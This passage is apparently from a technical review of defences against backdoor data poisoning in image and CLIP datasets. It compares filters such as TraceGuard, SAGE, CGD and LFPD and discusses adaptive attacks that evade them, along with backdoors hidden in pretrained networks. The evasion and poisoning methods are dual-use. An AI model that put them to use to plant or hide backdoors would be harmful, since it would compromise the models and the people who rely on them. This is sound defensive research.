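With FLARE, attacks succeeded only 4.5% to 10.2% of the time, but the method discarded so much data that accuracy fell to between 46% and 55%. SAGE kept accuracy above 92%.

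Corner matching would have the best chance of doing better on the patch trigger. A defender with two verified poisoned images could match every other image against those two, which would make about 100,000 pairs. This would need no cover samples or network training, but neither paper tests it. An attacker could defeat both approaches by making the poisoned images less alike.

### Comparing images with their captions

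*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter for datasets of images and text that needs neither class labels nor verified examples. The filter uses a fixed CLIP model to find the ten images nearest to each image and the ten captions nearest to each caption.

One of its six measures is the average similarity between an image's caption and the captions of the nearest images. A photograph of a frog with a caption about bananas should score low, because the nearest images have captions about frogs. Other measures record how often a phrase recurs in the dataset and whether deleting a phrase makes the caption more similar to those of nearby images.

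TraceGuard combines the measures into five rankings and counts how many place each example in the top tenth. It then chooses how much to remove by maximising *p*(*c* − 2), where *p* is the share of the dataset selected and *c* is the average count inside the selection minus the average outside. If the top 2% gives a *c* of 4 and the top 10% gives a *c* of 3, the values are 0.04 and 0.10, so TraceGuard selects 10%. If *c* for the top 10% were 2.3 instead, its value would be 0.03 and TraceGuard would select 2%. It then adjusts the selection, for example by looking for unusual phrases that many selected examples share.

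Across 19 attack settings, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. The best rival filter removed 46.9% of the poisoned examples and 23.0% of the clean ones. In 13 of the settings, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time against a model trained on the filtered data.

Removing most of the poison does not always stop an attack. In one case, TraceGuard removed 91% of the poison, but the attack's success rate rose from 93.1% to 94.0%. In one of Han and colleagues' tests, the neighbour vote removed only 13% of the poison, yet the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 20%.

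TraceGuard also discards examples from datasets without poison. It removed 5% to 10% when the data came from a single source and 20% when it came from a mixture of sources. For one attack, it missed the poison at all four tested poisoning rates below 5%, so its results are a weak guide to rates like the 0.3% in the LFPD test.

A labelled dataset such as CIFAR-10 has no captions, but one can use class names instead, as Li and colleagues did in two of their settings. Caption similarity then depends mostly on how many nearby images share the label, so the measure is close to the vote used by Peri and colleagues.

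The table compares the methods' requirements and what each can show a person:

| Method | Labels | Verified images | Source of the features | Evidence a person can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner or SIFT matching alone | Not needed | Clean pairs, to set a cut-off | Fixed formula | The matching regions |
| LFPD | Needed | Clean images from every class | Fixed formula, then the suspect data | The matching regions |
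| Neighbour vote | Needed | None, but clean data to train the network | Outside network | Nearby images and their labels |
| SAGE | Needed only to balance the clean examples | 22 in the main CIFAR-10 tests | Network trained on CIFAR-100 | The most similar verified images |
| CGD | Needed | None | CLIP and the suspect data | The class that CLIP predicts |
| TraceGuard | Captions or class names | None | CLIP | Repeated phrases and nearby examples |

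A matched region could help a reviewer most when poisoned images have correct labels, because professional annotators missed most such images in Zeng and colleagues' test. The reviewer would see two crops with the same patch, and could dismiss a match on a watermark or date stamp. When the label is wrong, CLIP's prediction is simpler evidence, because a person who sees a frog labelled "airplane" doesn't need to find the trigger.

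### Backdoors in the outside network

A corner detector has no training data for an attacker to poison, but a network pretrained on outside data could already contain a backdoor when the defender downloads it. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) hid backdoors in pretrained image networks, including CLIP and DINOv2. The backdoor is inactive at release and becomes active after a victim fine-tunes the network on clean images. The backdoor's success rate reached 97% in some settings. Six of the seven defences they tried did not reliably remove it, and the seventh works only on CLIP.

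SAGE, CGD and TraceGuard don't fine-tune the outside network, so this backdoor would probably stay inactive. The attacker also has to make a good guess about the victim's task. The experiment shows that a network can seem normal and still contain a backdoor, but it doesn't show that an attacker can defeat a filter this way. A backdoor can also arise by accident, as in the public CLIP model that responded to Huang and colleagues' birthday-cake pattern.

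*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* reports the most direct test, which ran CGD with a backdoored CLIP. Even when CLIP and the suspect data had the same trigger and target class, the attack succeeded only 0.1% of the time after the defence. CLIP would not have flagged the poisoned images, but the suspect network's low loss on them did. The test used a plain BadNets trigger. Cover samples should make the suspect network's losses less useful for detection, so a backdoored CLIP might do more damage in attacks that use them.

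With SAGE, the defender trains the network, so the main risk is that someone has tampered with the defender's copy of CIFAR-100.

An attacker can also adapt the poison to the outside network without changing the network. Li and colleagues simulated an attacker with full knowledge of TraceGuard. For one attack, changing both images and text reduced the share of poison removed to 1%, but it also reduced the attack's success rate without a defence from 87% to 8%. For another attack, two alternative wordings reduced the share removed to 13% and raised the success rate after filtering from 1.6% to 16.5%.

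### Are hand-designed descriptors steadier?

He and colleagues argue that SIFT descriptors are less sensitive than raw pixels to small changes made by an attacker. They write this as an inequality in which the distance between the old and new descriptors is much smaller than the distance between the old and new images. But the two distances have different scales. With Lowe's scaling, two descriptors are at most √2, or about 1.4, apart. Changing every colour value in a 224 by 224 image by one level puts the new image about 388 levels from the old one, or 1.5 if the values run from 0 to 1. Even two unrelated descriptors would be closer together than that, so the inequality is weak evidence that the descriptors are stable.

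Their experiments measure classification accuracy, not how far the descriptors move. They added SIFT features to a vision transformer and attacked it with small changes designed to cause errors. The table converts the size of these changes to levels, assuming the experiment's colour values run from 0 to 1.

| Largest change | CIFAR-10, transformer alone | CIFAR-10, with SIFT | CIFAR-100, transformer alone | CIFAR-100, with SIFT |
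|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.9% | 96.8% | 89.9% | 84.7% |
| 0.26 levels | 48.4% | 60.6% | 34.7% | 29.3% |
| 1.4 levels | 4.1% | 41.1% | 9.2% | 15.2% |
| 2.6 levels | 0.8% | 24.6% | 2.7% | 8.8% |
| 8.1 levels | 0.0% | 2.8% | 0.1% | 1.5% |

SIFT improved accuracy considerably on CIFAR-10 when the changes were between one and three levels. On CIFAR-100 it reduced accuracy at the two smallest sizes tested, contrary to the paper's claim of an improvement at every size. At eight levels, the smallest limit in Han and colleagues' tests, accuracy was close to zero with or without SIFT.

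The gains may also be overstated. The attack follows the gradient, which indicates how each pixel affects the error, but SIFT's selection of keypoints has no ordinary gradient. He and colleagues don't explain how the attack handled this step. If it ignored how pixels affect the keypoints, it didn't target them.

Small changes to an opaque patch should have little effect on matching, even with LFPD's raw windows. Suppose an attacker changes every pixel in two copies of a patch by up to eight levels. The matching windows are then at most √400 × 16 = 320 apart. If unrelated windows differ by about 60 levels per pixel, they start 1,200 apart, and the changes can bring them no closer than 880. The ratio of the matching distance to the unrelated distance is therefore at most about 0.36, still below LFPD's limit of 0.5.

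### The cost of comparing every pair

SAGE takes about 30 minutes to train on one graphics processor and then four minutes to check 50,000 images. CGD takes less than three minutes on CIFAR-10, after about 17 minutes to train the suspect network. Neither method has to compare every image with every other one.

Matching all of CIFAR-10 means comparing 1.25 billion pairs of images. With ten corners per image, each pair needs 100 window comparisons, or 125 billion in total. Comparing two 400-pixel windows takes about 1,200 arithmetic operations (a subtraction, a multiplication and an addition for each pixel). A larger image might have 400 SIFT keypoints, so each pair would need 160,000 comparisons, each on 128 numbers. The table gives the time for the arithmetic alone on a processor that sustains 10 trillion operations per second.

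| | 50,000 images | 1 million images |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 1.25 billion | 500 billion |
| Window comparisons, ten corners per image | 125 billion | 50 trillion |
| Time for windows | 15 seconds | 1.7 hours |
| Descriptor comparisons, 400 SIFT keypoints per image | 200 trillion | 80 quadrillion |
| Time for SIFT | 2.1 hours | 36 days |

A dataset 20 times larger has 400 times as many pairs. Real programs would take longer because they also have to move the data and sort the distances, but a full comparison of CIFAR-10 with ten corners per image looks feasible. Running time becomes a serious obstacle with many keypoints and large datasets.

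Image search avoids most comparisons by using an index that groups similar descriptors, such as Jing and Baluja's hashing. TraceGuard compares every pair in datasets of up to 30,000 examples and uses an index called HNSW for larger ones. HNSW links each item to some of its near neighbours, and a search follows these links to items closer and closer to the query, examining only a small part of the dataset. TraceGuard's time to compute features and initial scores grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset, up to about 600,000 examples.

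A corner matcher could use the same kind of index. One million images with ten corners each have 10 million windows. Returning the 50 nearest windows for each would give at most 500 million candidate image pairs. The matcher would still need to compare all the corners in each pair, because LFPD's ratio test uses the second-nearest window in the same image. This would take at most 50 billion window comparisons, instead of 50 trillion without the index. The index might miss some matches, and plain areas such as sky could fill the list of nearest windows with harmless candidates.

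Guo and colleagues avoid the full comparison by matching images only within batches, so the number of comparisons per epoch grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. But two given images are less likely to share a batch as the dataset grows. With batches of 128, they do so about once in 394 epochs on CIFAR-10, but only once in about 7,900 epochs in a dataset of one million images. If the number of triggered images stayed the same, the pair term would have almost no effect.

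LFPD's final detector still relies on features that a network learned from the suspect images. Searching an index for large groups of matching images would avoid both that training and the attacker's influence on the learned features, but the defender would still need a way to tell a trigger from a watermark.
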